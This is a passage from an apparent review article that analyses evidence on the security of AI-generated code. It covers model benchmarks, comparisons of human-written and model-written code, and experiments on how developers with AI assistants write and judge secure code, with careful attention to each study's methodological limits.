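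| What the prompt contained | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| The task and a general instruction to write secure code | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| The task and guidance found by keyword search | 13.2% | 50.6% |
| The task and guidance from the best search by meaning | 5.6% | 25.8% |
| The task and guidance that a researcher picked by hand | 9.1% | 21.5% |

The general instruction was to act as a senior software engineer and always produce secure, modern code. It contained no facts about Java, yet it halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate. GPT-5.5 could evidently avoid many of these mistakes but didn't do so without the instruction. The same instruction did little for Llama, perhaps because Llama had less relevant knowledge. Tests without security instructions can therefore understate what models are capable of, but their results still matter because many people never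 give such an instruction.

In the conditions with guidance, a search program picked the five most relevant passages from a library of 2,954, which included official documentation, examples of safe code and descriptions of common mistakes. This helped both models, and searching by meaning worked much better for Llama than matching keywords. When the search program could draw only on the descriptions of mistakes, GPT-5.5 made no detectable mistakes in 1,016 valid programs. But those descriptions covered the same 13 types of mistake that the researchers were checking for, so they came close to telling the model what it would be tested on. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the result can't show how the model would do on other flaws. The safe code examples are a fairer test because they weren't written for these tasks, and with them the rate of detectable mistakes was 10.5%.

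The prompt may have caused some of the baseline failures. Every prompt asked for a complete program in a single class, with a main function to test it. When a self-contained demonstration needs a password, the easy solution is to write one into the code, which counts as a misuse. GPT-5.5's remaining problems included key storage and deriving a key from a password, where this shortcut is most tempting. It made no detectable mistakes with digital signatures or random numbers. Someone who asked for the same functions as part of a working product might get different code.

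The failure rate in the study also depends on how it is calculated. GPT-5.5 misused a function in 36.6% of its valid programs, or 34.5% of all 1,080 programs it wrote. If invalid programs also count as failures, it failed on 40.2% of the 1,080.

Lu and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Reasoning probably helps, though it is hard to say how much. In Veracode's October 2025 round, GPT-5 with reasoning passed 70% of the tasks, while GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason, passed 52%. Veracode suggests that reasoning works like an internal code review. But the two models may differ in other ways, and Veracode also thinks OpenAI probably trained its models on security tasks. The gap was much smaller across all the models in Veracode's July 2026 report, where those with reasoning averaged 56% and those without it averaged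 51%. A model's size and whether it specialized in coding made almost no difference in that report.

Unlike models tested on a single answer, agents can run a scanner on their own code and fix what it finds. Veracode tests models without any surrounding tools, so its scores don't reflect this. Neither do those of Lu and colleagues, who suggest that such loops may improve security. According to Vonk, Veracode concludes that a mid-priced model with its scanner beats a top model without one. Some advantage is inevitable in any test graded by the same scanner, because an agent that removes everything the scanner flags will get a perfect score. A convincing experiment would let the agent use one tool and judge the result with another, or with real attacks. The scanner would probably still help with injection flaws, but it would do little for the shop's invoice page.

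SusVibes gives another reason not to expect too much from simple remedies. Adding hints to the feature request about the likely vulnerability didn't solve the problem. A warning may be enough when the model has to choose between two ways of writing one line, but in a large project the agent also has to find every place where the warning applies.

### From failed tasks to vulnerable code

People often cite Veracode's 45% as if it applied to all AI-written code, and Veracode has encouraged this. Its Spring 2026 post says that, without security guidance, "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities". Its summer infographic cites an estimate that AI writes half of all committed code, and applies the 44% failure rate to "half a codebase". Wysopal was more careful in the July press release, where he said models fail on nearly half of the tasks "where security is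 needed".

Veracode tested only functions where one of four flaws was possible, so its failure rate measures how often models write vulnerable code in such functions. Most code, such as code that adds up prices, sorts lists or moves a button, gives a programmer no opportunity to write a SQL injection or an XSS flaw. Estimating the rate for a whole codebase would require knowing how common the functions with that opportunity are.

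Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions of 20 lines each, and 50 of them offer an opportunity for one of the four flaws. If it fails 45% of the time, it introduces about 22 flaws, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines, and roughly 98% of its functions have none of these flaws. If 200 of the functions offer an opportunity, it introduces 90 flaws, or 4.5 per 1,000 lines. Both hypothetical cases are compatible with Veracode's result, though far less than half the code is vulnerable in either. Researchers who study real repositories have to find the flaws by other means.

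The mix of flaws would also matter. Veracode's test has as many tasks for log injection as for SQL injection, but a real program may write to its log hundreds of times and query its database in only a few places, or the reverse. A company that builds websites with a framework that neutralizes text automatically will see fewer XSS flaws than the test suggests, while one that asks for plain Java may see more flaws of every type.

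Flaws in AI-written code could be less common than someone would guess from Veracode's 45%, but they could also be more common. A function passes Veracode's test if the scanner doesn't find one particular flaw, so it could still have others. The tests also include nothing like the invoice page or a feature that lacks a login check, and BaxBench and SusVibes suggest that models often make these broader mistakes.

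These tests are better suited to comparing models on the same tasks and showing which flaws they still introduce. But Pearce's scenarios have been public since 2021, and Veracode has published at least one of its tasks, so later models may have been trained on them and improved on the tests without writing more secure code elsewhere.

Most of the tests also have no human baseline. Wysopal's claim that models do about as badly as people can't come from his company's 80 tasks, since nobody has published programmers' scores on them. A person who had to fill in one function, with no idea where its data came from and no mention of security, might well leave the log entry uncleaned too. In SusVibes the human score is zero, because the researchers kept only features that people had first written with a vulnerability. The agent's 10.5% is far below a perfect score, but it is better than the original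 programmers did on those 200 tasks.

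## Human and AI code compared on the same tasks

To get a human baseline for a model's failure rate, most researchers take code that people have already written, work out what it was supposed to do, and have a model do the same job separately. This costs less than hiring programmers to write new code, which researchers rarely do. But someone chose the existing code, and other people may already have reviewed it, patched it or found a flaw in it. Much of the disagreement between the comparisons comes from how the human code was chosen and what had happened to it beforehand.

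### Functions rebuilt from their descriptions

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 programming tasks that people had already done. A scanner reported at least one security flaw in 30.2% of the model's answers and 22.7% of the human ones. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026, and stronger models have come out since, but it is much closer to what programmers use now than the models in most other comparisons.

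The tasks come from a dataset that the same researchers had started earlier. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, began with 507,044 Python and Java functions from public GitHub projects. Each function came with a docstring, a short description for other people reading the code. The researchers removed the docstring and gave it to a model along with the function's signature, the line that names the function and its inputs. (For ChatGPT, another team had already done this in 2023.) For the shop's lookup page, the model would have received something like this:

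```python
def find_orders(db, name):
    """Return all orders placed by the given customer."""
```

The model wrote the rest, and the researchers ran the same static analysis tool, Semgrep, on both versions.

Egli and Balebako objected to this study's prompts, and the example shows why. The programmer who wrote the original function knew the rest of the project. Perhaps other code had already checked the name, or the project had its own function for running queries safely. The model had only a short description of a function someone else had already designed. These descriptions averaged about 25 tokens (words or parts of words).

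The comparison probably favors the human-written code. If a human-written function calls another function in the project to do something risky, such as running a system command, the scanner finds nothing dangerous in the function being tested. A model that wasn't given the rest of the project may write code that runs the command directly, which the scanner can detect. The human-written Python and Java functions also came from popular projects, whose members may have reviewed and patched them, while the model's versions were first drafts.

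Improta and colleagues later added 280,518 functions in C, a language common in operating systems. The table gives the share of functions in which Semgrep found at least one security flaw. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B for C.

| Language | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
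| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Both papers report the same Python and Java figures, so they count as one piece of evidence for those languages. In Java, every model did worse than the human programmers, and in Python all but Qwen did clearly worse. The results in C were mixed. The human C code had 13,565 findings in the scanner's top severity levels, while each model's had between 5,941 and 11,491.

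The C result also depends on whether findings are counted per function or per line. The human code had more findings per function, but its functions were longer, averaging 26 lines to the models' 11. Dividing all the findings by the number of lines gives about 8 per 1,000 lines for the human code and more than 10 for every model's.

Counting flaws per line makes a model look worse if its code is concise, while counting them per function makes it look better if its code leaves things out. Improta and colleagues think the models left out error handling and unusual cases, but nobody ran the functions to check. About 16% of Qwen's C answers were empty or too malformed for the scanning tools to read, so the tools couldn't find flaws in them.

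Claude Opus 4.8 wrote functions closer in length to the human ones, averaging 79% to 99% as long depending on the language. They had about as many ordinary defects (933, against 947 in the human code). In Python, though, the scanner found security flaws in 28% of the model's answers and 15.5% of the human ones. It found serious flaws in 15 of the model's 200 answers and 3 of the 200 human ones. The gap in security flaws was smaller in C and Java. The difference in C (46.5% against 40%) was borderline statistically significant, and the difference in Java (16% against 12.5%) could be chance.

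The choice of tasks probably makes the gap look wider than it would on a random sample. Improta and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of the older models had each produced three or more problems on it, with at least one type of problem in common. They set no such condition for the human code. A task that causes problems for two models is likely to cause them for a third, and Claude produced one of the shared types of problem on 62.8% of the tasks. The human code also had more flaws than usual on these tasks, though, so they were probably risky for anyone.

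### Flaws that people had already made

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, by contrast, chose places where people had introduced vulnerabilities. They used a public collection of C and C++ vulnerabilities, each linked to the commit that fixed it. For 153 of them, they deleted the flawed lines and everything below them in the file, and let Copilot continue from there. They compared its suggestion with the original flaw and with the fix. When the suggestion matched neither exactly, three graduate students judged which one it resembled, without knowing which was the flaw and which was the fix.

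Copilot repeated the flaw in 51 cases (33.3%) and wrote the fix in 39 (25.5%). In the other 63 (41.2%) it wrote something else, and nobody checked that code for flaws.

Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot is not as bad as people at introducing vulnerabilities, but their design could hardly have produced any other answer. They picked only places where a person had introduced a flaw, so the human failure rate was 100%, and Copilot would have done better even if it had repeated 152 of the 153 flaws. A second group of programmers, given the same half-finished files, would probably have avoided many of the flaws too.

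Copilot's training data may also have included some of the fixes. Copilot wrote the fix for 15.7% of the flaws published in 2017 and 40.6% of those published in 2019. Asare and colleagues doubt that copying explains much of this, because GitHub had reported that Copilot rarely reproduces long passages from its training data, but they had no access to that data.

The results by type of flaw are more useful, though the numbers are small. Copilot did worst at input validation, checking that data from outside the program is acceptable. Whenever its suggestion matched either the flawed or the fixed code, it matched the flawed code. It wrote the fix more often than the flaw for null pointer errors, where a program tries to use data that isn't there, and for integer overflow, where a number is too large for the space set aside for it. Asare and colleagues think these two flaws are easier to avoid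 because the fixes are relatively simple.

### Old answers from a forum

In *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) compared ChatGPT with Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website that programmers copied code from long before they had AI. They took security-related Java questions from a dataset covering 2008 to 2017, gave the text of each to GPT-3.5, and asked for code that would compile. They then scanned the human and AI answers with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool. Both snippets in a pair had to compile without edits, which left 108 pairs from an initial 3,739 human snippets.

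CodeQL reported 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's code and 302 in the human code. ChatGPT's total is 18% lower, though Hamer and colleagues put the difference at 20% because they divide it by the midpoint of the two totals. But slightly more of ChatGPT's snippets had at least one vulnerability (87, compared with 83 of the human snippets).

The difference in totals was statistically significant only in a test that treats each flaw as independent. But the flaws were clustered, with 24 in one Stack Overflow snippet. When Hamer and colleagues compared the snippets pair by pair, which suits the design better, the difference could have been chance (p = 0.25). The totals also include some findings that are hardly vulnerabilities, such as comparisons that always give the same result, because the researchers used rules that cover code quality as well as security.

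The Stack Overflow answers were also a weak baseline. Volunteers had written them years earlier, often just to illustrate a point, and some may have used encryption methods that were acceptable then but that a modern scanner flags. ChatGPT had its largest numerical advantage in weak cryptography, with 95 cases against 122 in the Stack Overflow answers. Comparing a model with old human code makes the model look better if nobody has updated that code, but worse if a project has reviewed and patched it.

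### What a fair comparison would need

Egli and Balebako's standard for a "species-fair" comparison comes down to five criteria:

1. People and models get the same instructions.
2. Their code runs in the same environment, with the same libraries.
3. The people's expertise matches the model's level, so that a study doesn't set a weak model against senior engineers or a strong one against students.
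4. Code has to work before anyone assesses its security.
5. Each task is repeated often enough that one lucky or unlucky answer doesn't decide the result.

Among the earlier studies, Sherlock Licorish and colleagues did best on the first criterion. In 2025 they gave a person and a model the same prompts for 72 software tasks and used static analysis to check the results for vulnerabilities, among other things. But one person wrote all the human code, as Egli and Balebako point out. If that person habitually writes passwords into code, people in general will seem to do so. This bias could make human code look more or less secure than it typically is, and adding more tasks wouldn't remove it. Licorish and colleagues were cautious about the outcome and ended their title with "The Jury is Still Out!"

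Egli and Balebako also tried their own method. They gave 13 Python exercises to five OpenAI models, 60 times each, and compared the results with solutions that people had published online. In the table, a dash marks a detail that they do not give in their account of Licorish's study.

| Study | Same instructions | Same environment | Matched expertise | Code must work | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
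| Asare and colleagues | Partly | Not run | No | No | No |
| Hamer and colleagues | Nearly | Compiled, not run | No | Must compile | No |
| Cotroneo and colleagues, Improta and colleagues | No | Not run | No | No | No |
| Licorish and colleagues | Yes | — | No | — | — |
| Egli and Balebako | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Models only |

Matched expertise is the hardest criterion to meet, and even Egli and Balebako's trial doesn't meet it. For the programming puzzles, they took human solutions from near the top of a public leaderboard, all of which worked. Only 2,615 of the 3,900 answers they had planned to collect from the models were correct. Comparing the models with top competitors favors the humans, but Egli and Balebako wanted to see where such an experiment fails, and they don't present the comparison as a finding about who writes better code.

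Comparing code without checking that it works would favor whichever side leaves more out, which in the C functions was probably the older models. The lack of repeated samples adds random error rather than a consistent bias, so it matters more for Hamer's 108 pairs than for half a million functions.

Unequal instructions can favor either the models or the people. Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, found fewer bugs in Python code written by models than in code written by people, but they didn't measure security. Some of the models had received worked examples or extra training, and Egli and Balebako argue that a fair test would have given the people comparable help.

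Their trial also suggests that the choice of task can matter more than the choice of model, since the exercise was a better predictor of whether the code worked than the model was. The scanner found too few security flaws for firm conclusions, but they seemed to cluster in the same exercises across models, and the human solutions seemed to share them. If that holds more widely, two careful studies could reach opposite results just by choosing different exercises.

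### Different mistakes

The comparisons differ on whether people or models write more flaws, but in the studies that sorted flaws by type, people and models produced different mixes. In Hamer's study, ChatGPT and the volunteers tended to make different mistakes on the same questions. 79% of the snippets with a vulnerability overlapped between the two sources, but only 25% of the distinct vulnerabilities did.

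Improta and colleagues' much larger dataset shows which flaws differ between human and AI code. The table gives the number of findings in the human code and the range across the three older models.

| Flaw | Language | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Python | 2,243 | 7,318 to 13,419 |
| Poor handling of unusual conditions | Python | 13,157 | 528 to 8,214 |
| SQL injection | Python | 1,152 | 1,179 to 1,305 |
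| Sensitive data written to logs | Java | 3,736 | 6,915 to 30,031 |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | Java | 784 | 901 to 5,199 |
| Buffer overflow | C | 29,164 | 14,231 to 22,454 |
| Race conditions | C | 3,089 | 3,739 to 6,593 |

Command injection works like SQL injection, except that the attacker's text becomes part of an operating system command. In the race conditions counted here, a program checks something, such as a file, and an attacker can change it before the program uses it. SQL injection was about equally common in Python code written by people and by models.

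Poor handling of unusual conditions made up half of the findings in human Python, but the scanner rated most of these as informational. Without them, the models' code had two to three times as many findings as the human code, a much wider gap than in the totals. In C, the models did better mainly because they wrote fewer buffer overflows.

The most consistent difference is that AI-written code more often contains passwords and keys. Hamer and colleagues also found this, using a different scanner and a different source of human code, with 36 cases in ChatGPT's snippets and 20 in the human ones. The prompts may be partly responsible, as in the encryption tasks of Lu and colleagues. Hamer and colleagues asked for code that would compile on its own, and Cotroneo's prompt included no project from which the model could fetch a password. A model working inside a real project might write passwords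 into the code less often.

Some of the differences also appear in the newer model. On the 600 selected tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had 26 command injection findings in Python, against 8 in the human code, and 18 race conditions in C, against 9. It was close to the human code on memory flaws in C. These counts are small and the tasks favored the human programmers, but the results fit the pattern from the older models.

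All of these counts come from scanners, which miss flaws like the one on the shop's invoice page. Either people or models could introduce many more flaws of that kind, and the tables would not show it.

The difference in flaw types matters for security even if the totals are equal. Improta and colleagues warn that programmers developed their review habits and tools around human mistakes. They advise reviewers of AI-written code to look for missing validation, leftover debugging output and hardcoded passwords, as well as overly complicated logic. A team that keeps its old checklist after switching to AI could let more flaws through, even if the AI-written code contains no more flaws than its programmers' code did.

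## How developers using AI assistants write and judge secure code

Tests of models leave out the programmer who decides which code to keep. To study the effect of AI assistants on programmers' work, researchers recruit programmers, give some of them an assistant, and compare the security of the code everyone submits. Some experiments also test whether having an assistant changes how well people judge their own code. This matters because an assistant could do harm even without making code more flawed, if its users became so confident that they stopped checking their code.

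### Five short tasks with a 2022 model

The main evidence that assistants make code less secure is an experiment with 47 people, most of them students. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 33 of them an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 none. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the web. The table shows the share of each group whose answer was secure.

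| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The difference was clearest in the encryption task, where 17 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote insecure code, compared with 2 of the 14 without it. Some of the assisted group's insecure code used ciphers that just swap one letter for another. In the folder task, the assistant's code often checked that a file's path started with the right folder name but not where the path led. People who got this right tended to already know about the problem or find it on the web, and Perry and colleagues suspect that those with the assistant searched less.

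The database task resembled the shop's lookup page, and the assistant often built its query by joining strings. Perry and colleagues report that 36% of the people with the assistant wrote a query open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the control group, a difference that would be statistically significant. But their results table gives 21% for the control group, and only that figure makes the group's answers add up to 14 people. If three people in the control group made the mistake instead of one, the difference could easily be due to chance.

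On the C task, the group with the assistant had slightly more secure answers, but many people solved an easier problem, for instance by leaving out the required commas. The only secure answer that met every requirement came from someone without the assistant.

Perry and colleagues write in their abstract that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code", which is stronger than their full analysis supports. When they adjusted for participants' backgrounds and the number of comparisons, the effect was not significant on any single task. Across all five tasks, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, with a p-value of 0.056. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The result is reasonable evidence that this model made code less secure on these tasks, but the control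 group of 14 people was too small to show by how much.

### Two experiments in C

In *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), 58 students had two weeks to write a shopping list program in C by filling in 11 functions. Some used an assistant, a smaller version of Codex that suggested code as they typed, and the rest worked without one. Those with the assistant produced at most about 10% more critical security bugs than those without.

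The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, but only 58 of the 105 who signed up finished enough code to analyze. If the assistant kept weaker programmers from giving up, the remaining groups were no longer quite comparable. Sandoval has since also pointed out that mistakes are so easy to make in C that both groups made many, which could hide a difference between them.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced the origin of the assisted group's bugs. The students had written 63% of them by hand, and 36% came from suggestions they had accepted. These percentages don't show whether the suggestions were safer than the students' own code, because that also depends on how much of the finished code came from each.

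In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) had 25 people, mostly graduate students, solve two problems in C. The easier one was writing a sign-in function, and the harder one was processing a file of transactions. Each person used Copilot for only one of the problems. CodeQL had missed every vulnerability in some trial solutions, so two people checked the code by hand for up to 13 types of flaw. They scored each solution from 0 (every flaw on the list) to 100 (none).

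The average score was 65.2 with Copilot and 66.3 without it. Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight wrote more secure code with Copilot and nine without. Asare and colleagues found more secure solutions with Copilot on the harder problem, but only 18 people solved that one. Most participants were also using Copilot for the first time, so the study is weak evidence about people who use it every day.

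### 159 freelancers and a web application

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments and one of the most recent. The researchers hired freelance developers from 42 countries to write part of a website in Python with the popular framework Flask. Visitors could register, log in, and add or delete links on a personal page. The developers worked in three groups of 53. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version, which ran on a different model. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security.

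Two researchers reviewed each solution and, if it worked, gave it one point for each of five flaws it avoided: SQL injection, XSS, poor input validation, insecure password storage and cross-site request forgery. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile website gets a logged-in user's browser to send the application a command, such as one to delete the user's links, and the application carries it out.

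| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working solutions | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| **Average score (0 to 5)** | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| XSS | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The differences in average score were not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but this does not show that Gemini made no difference. Jost and colleagues had chosen the number of participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a "medium" effect, which on their scale is a gap of roughly 0.64 points between the highest and lowest groups, with the remaining group halfway between. The gap they saw was 0.45 points, and they could score only 138 of the 159 solutions they had planned for. If the true differences were as large as the ones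 in the table, a study of this size would find them significant a little less than half the time.

Gemini's apparent benefit was mostly in password storage and SQL injection. In Veracode's tests, models also do well on injection and cryptography and badly on XSS, so participants' code may reflect the strengths and weaknesses of their assistant. The password result is the strongest, with a p-value of about 0.006 when all Gemini users are compared with the rest. But it is also the largest of five differences, and singling it out after seeing the results makes it somewhat weaker evidence. Almost everyone left the site open to request forgery, and only four people mentioned doing anything to prevent it.

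Programming experience did have a significant effect. According to the results table, about five more years of experience raised the odds of avoiding any one flaw by 23%, though the text gives 43%. That is equivalent to between a quarter and half a point. The estimate for paid Gemini was slightly larger, at about half a point, but less certain. These results don't establish Jost and colleagues' conclusion that Gemini can't fully replace experience, though they may be right. A direct test would compare beginners who have the assistant with experienced developers who don't.

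It is also getting hard to find developers for a control group who don't normally use AI. Only one of the 159 freelancers said they normally used no AI tools, and 34 of the 47 people scored in the no-AI group would have liked to have one. The study therefore compares people using AI with people who had to work without a tool they were used to. Jost and colleagues excluded seven people from the no-AI group who admitted to using AI anyway. If others used it without admitting it, the true effect of Gemini is probably larger than the table shows.

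### Two tasks that everybody failed

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied 44 professional developers working with security APIs, which are ready-made functions for jobs such as encrypting a connection. Each developer did two Java tasks, one with Copilot (running on OpenAI's GPT-4o) and one without. The simpler task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox using OAuth, which lets a program into someone's account without their password. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security.

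None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, a server proves its identity with a certificate, but nobody's program checked that the name on the certificate matched the intended server. On the same task, 19 of the 22 people without Copilot and 18 of the 22 with it used an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify one.

An experiment can't show which group did worse if everybody fails. Comparing individual flaws doesn't help much either, because most appeared in nearly all the solutions or hardly any. Mousavi and colleagues can conclude that Copilot didn't solve the problem, but a better or worse assistant might have produced the same result on tasks this hard.

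Copilot made a much bigger difference to whether the code worked than to whether it was secure. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot wrote a working program, taking 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 people without it, who took 62 minutes. Copilot doubled the number of working programs, and all of them were insecure. A company might never have shipped the broken programs, so the total number of vulnerabilities could rise even if their density stayed the same.

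### Whether the overconfidence comes from AI

Developers are overconfident when they believe their code is more secure than it is. To measure overconfidence, researchers have to ask developers how secure they think their code is and then inspect the code.

Perry and colleagues asked people to rate how secure their answer to each of five tasks was. People with the assistant gave higher ratings on average on all five tasks, although they had written fewer secure answers on four. The common claim that AI makes developers overconfident is based on this finding. It is suggestive, but the same people rated all five tasks, so a few optimistic people in the assistant group could have raised its average every time.

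Some of the paper's most striking figures come from very few people. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but only two people in the control group wrote such code. Perry and colleagues also found that people with secure answers trusted the assistant less than people with insecure ones. On the signing task, average trust was 1.0 for secure answers and 3.5 for insecure ones, but the 1.0 came from the only person with the assistant who got that task right.

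The security API study suggests that developers were already overconfident without AI assistants. Mousavi and colleagues asked developers after each task whether they believed they had solved it securely. The developers agreed or strongly agreed in 31 of 44 answers with Copilot and in 31 of 44 without it, but none of the solutions the researchers inspected in either group was fully secure. Developers said their code was insecure in eight cases without Copilot and three with it. This difference could be chance, and five of the eight cases were on the Gmail task, where many people without Copilot had no working program to be confident about.

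The freelancers in the Flask experiment were also overconfident. On average, those without AI rated the security of their solutions 5.23 on a seven-point scale, but their code avoided fewer than two of the five flaws. The ratings were slightly higher with Gemini, at 5.41 for the free version and 5.48 for the paid one, and so was the number of flaws avoided. Because the ratings and flaw counts use different scales, these figures don't measure the amount of overconfidence, but they give no sign that Gemini increased it.

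Jost and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may explain why people with a security background scored slightly lower than people without one (1.95 against 2.20). Without AI, the two groups scored almost the same. Most of the gap came from users of paid Gemini, among whom people without a security background averaged 2.68 and people with one averaged 2.00. Perhaps those without a security background took more of Gemini's advice, and the advice was better than what those with one wrote themselves. But this compares 19 people with 31, so the difference may be due to chance.

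Assistants can't have caused most of the overconfidence in these experiments, because people without one were overconfident too. Assistants may add to it, but the evidence for that comes mainly from one small study of a model from 2022.

### Security that nobody asked for

Developers can often write more secure code than they do. For *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (2026), Yardim, Serafini and colleagues hired 80 freelancers in 2024 to write the part of a website that registers new users and stores their passwords. A careful programmer's code adds a random value called a salt to each password, runs the combination through a hash function, and stores the result instead of the password. Hash functions are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, so a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords. The researchers divided the freelancers into four groups of 20, gave each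 group different instructions, and scored the solutions from 0 to 7.

| Instruction | Average score on first attempt | People who stored passwords as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 15 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 17 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 3 |
| Both | 3.3 | 6 |

Asking for security made a large difference, while telling people to use AI made no significant one. The researchers then asked the 41 people who had stored plain text to fix it, and 35 sent in a new version. The average in the group with no instructions rose to 5.2, so most of these people could have done the job from the start, at least with help from the web or an AI tool. GPT-5.5 responded similarly to a request for security in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

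But eight of the 80 freelancers used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and some of them believed it was encryption. The freelancers had rated their own knowledge of secure password storage at 5.3 out of 7.

Yardim and colleagues also report that, in the group told to use AI and to store passwords securely, people who used AI scored significantly higher than people who didn't. This comparison is weak because participants chose for themselves whether to use AI. Six of the seven who ignored the instruction to use it also ignored the one about passwords, at least on their first attempt, so they may just have read the instructions carelessly.

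When a developer leaves security out of the task, it tends to disappear from the prompt too. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent that people control by typing commands. By the paper's main count, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just been talking about it. (Another passage says that 12 of the 14 left it out.)

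Only two of the engineers noticed a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw at once that the agent's feature for editing user profiles took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The shop's invoice page had the same kind of omission. The other engineer just asked the agent whether any security concerns remained.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that assistants lead developers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. This is plausible, because a programmer who writes a database query by hand has to choose how to build it, while one who receives a finished query only has to approve it. But the study did not observe anyone working without AI, and developers neglected security before they had assistants. In an earlier version of the password study, run before ChatGPT, every student who got no security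 instruction stored the passwords as plain text.

The developers in the security API study knew that the researchers would assess security, but this hardly changed their prompts. Seven of the 44 mentioned security to Copilot, and five of those copied the words from the task description. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to review the code and improve its security. This helped, but mainly with flaws that Copilot could detect. On the connection task, it fixed the encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing name check in 42%. On the Gmail task, it gave some advice about storing secrets but never raised three of the flaws that every solution had.

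### What people say about checking, and what they do

Professional developers generally say that they don't trust AI code and that they check it. In *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024), 27 professionals said they used assistants for security-critical work despite their doubts, and reviewed the suggestions much as they would a colleague's code.

Observing developers gives less reassuring results than interviewing them. In a laboratory version of the password study, Yardim and colleagues recorded the screens of 21 computer science students and interviewed them afterwards. Fourteen said they didn't trust an AI tool's security suggestions, but only two checked each piece of code before using it. Students may be less careful than the experienced professionals in the interviews, and those in the study had no real users to protect. Even so, observation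 is a better way to measure how much people check than asking them.

Some students received secure advice from ChatGPT but didn't use it. One followed every suggestion in a reply except the secure hash function it recommended. Another received a secure example but couldn't install the library it needed. The student told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible and asked again how to hash a password. The new answer met that constraint but used a fast hash with no salt. The student pasted it in and scored 2 out of 7.

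Twelve of the freelancers in the Flask experiment said they trusted Gemini because it explained its suggestions well, and one of them mentioned the comments it had added to the code. Another 17 trusted it because its suggestions had mostly worked. Neither reason is good evidence of security, since an insecure query can run and come with a clear explanation. These are also the freelancers' own accounts of why they trusted Gemini. To measure how much explanations affect trust, Jost and colleagues would have had to give some people the same code without explanations.

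### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments used different assistants, tasks, people and scores, so it would be surprising if they all agreed.

| Study | Assistant | Participants | Task | Measure of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Codex, in a separate window | 47, mostly students | Five short tasks in three languages | Secure, partly secure or insecure |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Smaller Codex, suggesting code as people typed | 58 students | One program in C | Rate of critical bugs |
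| Asare and colleagues | Copilot | 25, mostly graduate students | Two problems in C | Share of listed flaws avoided |
| Jost and colleagues | Gemini, free or paid | 159 freelancers | Part of a website in Python | Five flaws, one point each |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot with GPT-4o | 44 professionals | Two security APIs in Java | Any known misuse |

These studies disagree less than they seem to. Sandoval and colleagues and Asare and colleagues found that an assistant made little overall difference in C, as did Perry and colleagues on their one C task. The main contrast is between Perry's Python and JavaScript tasks, where the assistant seemed to harm security, and the newer experiments, where it didn't.

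Better models probably explain part of the difference between the two experiments. In Perry's experiment, SQL injection was more common among people with the assistant (36% against 21%, according to the paper's table). In the Flask experiment, it was less common, at about 11% of all Gemini users against 21% of the others. By then, models had become good at writing safe queries. The participants also differed. Perry's students were often writing in a language they barely knew, and one said that in JavaScript, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did". The freelancers in the Flask experiment all listed Python as a skill.

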